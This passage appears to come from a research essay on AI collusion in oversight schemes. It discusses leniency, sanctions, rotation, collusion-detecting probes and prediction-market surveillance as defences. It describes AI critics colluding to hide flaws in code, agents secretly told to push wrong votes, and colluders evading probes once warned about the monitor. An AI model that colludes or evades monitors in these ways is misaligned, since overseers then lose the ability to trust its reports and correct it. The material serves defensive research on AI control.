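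Leniency depends on the colluders knowing that they are colluding. A trading algorithm that has learned to trade cautiously, or a critic that has learned not to object, may have no deal to confess. Models might also file false reports about rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. And if a developer can easily reset or copy a model, the threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent.

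Sanctions make collusion less profitable. For AI systems they could mean lower rewards, less memory, fewer tools or exclusion from the task. The paper describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms and incurred a penalty for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. But an overseer can compare a price with an average, while a critic's silence is harder to measure. The overseer must also work out which model is responsible, and a developer could change a punished model slightly and release it under a new name. If the penalties also fall on legitimate cooperation, models may stop doing that too.

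Market designers try to prevent collusion. Bidders find it harder to signal their intentions and notice betrayal in sealed-bid auctions than in open ones. When the European Commission suspected container shipping lines of signalling future price rises through public announcements, it made them stop the announcements instead of fining them. In France, three mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012. The original three then launched low-cost brands to keep their customers.

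An overseer could apply similar measures by collecting critics' reports before any critic sees another's, hiding who wrote each change and regularly bringing in new critics. But critics that can't share findings may catch fewer faults as a group, and models might still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions. The defences can also conflict, because a model that can't communicate freely may be unable to report a deal.

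Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating model versions, partners and overseers, much as organisations rotate staff. But Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The rule didn't stop false reporting, presumably because the next auditor also needed the plants' business. Rotating critics would achieve little if they all depended on the coding model's developers or were all copies of one model.

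Overseers could monitor AI systems using the detailed logs these systems can keep of their messages and actions. Random audits make it harder for models to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But to distinguish coordination from similar behavior caused by similar training, an overseer needs to know how honest models would have behaved in the same situation, which she may have no record of. If models can work out what triggers a penalty, they may learn to avoid the trigger while continuing to collude.

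### Detectors that find the instruction instead of the decision

Researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. Rose and colleagues (2026) reported that probes could separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found three problems with how researchers had tested such probes.

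In the first set of simulations, committees of three to eight AI agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, one or more agents received secret instructions to push the wrong option. In the second set, code review boards decided whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

One problem was scoring the detector after the vote. By then, successful colluders have voted for the wrong option, so a rule that looks for such a vote had an AUC of 0.99, but it caught nothing before the vote. The scores of two language models that judged the discussions also fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

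Another problem with earlier tests was that every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. A probe trained by the published method couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The researchers' best probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the other runs. But it too relied mostly on the instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A second probe, trained on agents that all had the same instruction and chose whether to join, kept an AUC of 0.73. It responds more to the decision, but it caught only 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm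 rate. If colluders were active in 1% of reviews, about two in three of the second probe's alarms would be false.

The third problem was that monitors reading only the public discussion often had little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. Even a classifier given what every agent had argued for in each round caught only 5% of attempts. A probe's lead over text monitors therefore doesn't show that it detects a decision to collude.

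Probes may still be useful when the overseer can't see the instruction, such as when an attacker slips it into the model's input. They also responded when the researchers trained the goal into the model and gave no instruction. In that test, the strongest probe flagged every colluding group but also 21 to 28% of the honest ones, because its alarm threshold was no longer suitable. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

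Colluders also escaped detection more often when they knew about the monitor. With a fixed threshold, detection fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned all the agents, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. On another team's examples, in which agents had colluded without being told to, the probe did no better than chance. A simple word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.89 on those examples because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Probes also require access to every agent's internal activity, which a company doesn't have for most models it rents from someone else.

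### Why prediction markets still have police

Traders in a prediction market have opposing financial incentives, yet the exchanges still run surveillance and impose fines. In August 2026, Kalshi permanently banned the former US congressman George Santos over a market on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), the company found reasonable cause to believe that he had placed large bets and then made public statements, some false or misleading, to move the price. It put his profit at about $17,840 and imposed a penalty of $71,356. The CFTC separately ordered him to pay $35,000 (Law360, *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*) and banned him from trading for three years (Dawson, 2026, *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*).

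Other traders couldn't protect this market by betting on the truth, because Santos could decide the outcome. Kalshi's rules already barred people from betting on events they could influence, but someone has to enforce a rule like this. Kalshi's penalty was four times the profit. Counting only money, it would deter a trader with the same opportunity if he thought his chance of getting caught was above one in four. The CFTC's fine lowers that threshold to about one in six.

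NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes a 16-person surveillance team that receives hundreds of alerts a day from a system that draws on social media, campaign finance records and banking data. The head of the team wouldn't discuss what triggers an alert, because traders who knew could avoid setting one off. Kalshi uses campaign finance records to block campaign staff from betting on elections, but one staffer told NPR they had got around the block. According to NPR, the CFTC has left most of this policing to the companies.

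These cases show that exchanges don't rely on opposing traders alone, but not how much surveillance reduces manipulation, because nobody knows how many manipulators go undetected. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC also told platforms to address the risk of manipulation before they list bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event.

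Some policing of prediction markets makes their prices less accurate. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that US authorities have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts that predicted the capture of Nicolás Maduro. If he used inside knowledge, his bets would have made the price more accurate. A government still has good reasons to forbid such trades, because they can reveal secrets. But an overseer who applied the same rule to everyone with inside knowledge of the coding model would lose some of her best sources of evidence.

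### How safeguards can do harm

Safeguards can also silence useful objectors without banning anyone. Suppose a critic earns 10 points for a valid objection and loses 15 for a false one, so it gains on average by objecting if it is more than 60% sure. If the overseer raises the penalty to 40 to stop invented faults, the critic needs to be more than 80% sure. A critic that is 70% sure the login change is broken will now keep quiet, although the reviewer would probably want to hear about it.

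Each new rule also gives the parties something else to game. Idowu and colleagues point out that if the reward for exposing collusion is too high, reporting it may become more profitable than the work itself. Even the accuracy bonus in Gujarat had a possible loophole. The published formula lets positive and negative errors cancel out, so an auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could still look accurate.

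False confidence may be the most serious danger. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that her critics are colluding. A clean result from the probe that caught 45% of attempts should lower her estimate only to about 12%. If she trusts the near-perfect scores from earlier tests instead, she will all but rule out collusion and may stop looking for other evidence.

Weak safeguards can also waste money when nobody is deceived by them. Before the experiment, Gujarat required auditors to renew their certification every two years and threatened to decertify any who filed false reports. The regulator still trusted the audits so little that it hardly used them. Industry went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up.

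These objections apply most to penalties and detectors, which depend on someone recognising misconduct correctly. They apply less to changing who chooses and pays the checker, which removes a reason to lie without relying on anyone to detect lies. But the Gujarat experiment also needed back-checks, so an overseer should expect to do some checking herself.

The table lists these defences with others from earlier sections, such as the critic's word limit, longer settlement windows, the consistency check for small biases and the stability requirement in debate.

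| Failure | Defence | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker depends on the party it checks | Random assignment, central pay, back-checks and accuracy pay | Field experiment by Duflo and colleagues: false reports fell from 29% to about 5% | About $1,300 per plant; needs results that someone can recheck |
| Errors are too rare to be worth looking for | Random audits that the overseer commits to, or planted faults | Theory and simulation | Many checks find nothing; checkers may recognise planted faults |
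| The objector can't find the fault | Outside tests, or reviewers with different training | Pooling several human audits found more sabotage than a single audit | Someone must pick out the right diagnosis |
| A wrong argument hides its flaw | Stability requirement | Proof | Rejects some correct arguments |
| The judge favours long objections | Word limit for the critic | Training runs without it collapsed | Some valid objections become less clear |
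| An unsuspected manipulator moves the price | Trade limits and an early close | Simulations by Huang and Shoham | More rounds; also slows true objections |
| A late trade tips the settlement | Longer contracts or an averaged price | After Polymarket began averaging, the success rate of late pushes fell from 27% to 2.5% | Slower settlement; no help if a trader controls the event |
| A trader controls the event | Trading bans, surveillance and fines | The Santos case; nobody has measured deterrence | Staff and false alerts; may exclude informed traders |
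| Small biases leak information without changing the verdict | Consistency check over many rounds | Proof; nobody has tested it on language models | The judge must examine many more steps |
| The parties keep up a deal over many rounds | Leniency, sanctions, sealed reports and rotation | Cartel cases and a few simulations; mostly untested on AI critics | False reports, lost cooperation and models that developers can reset |
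| Agents collude in secret | Probes that read internal activity | Mohsin and Rahman: the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at 1% false alarms | Access to every model's internals; false confidence |
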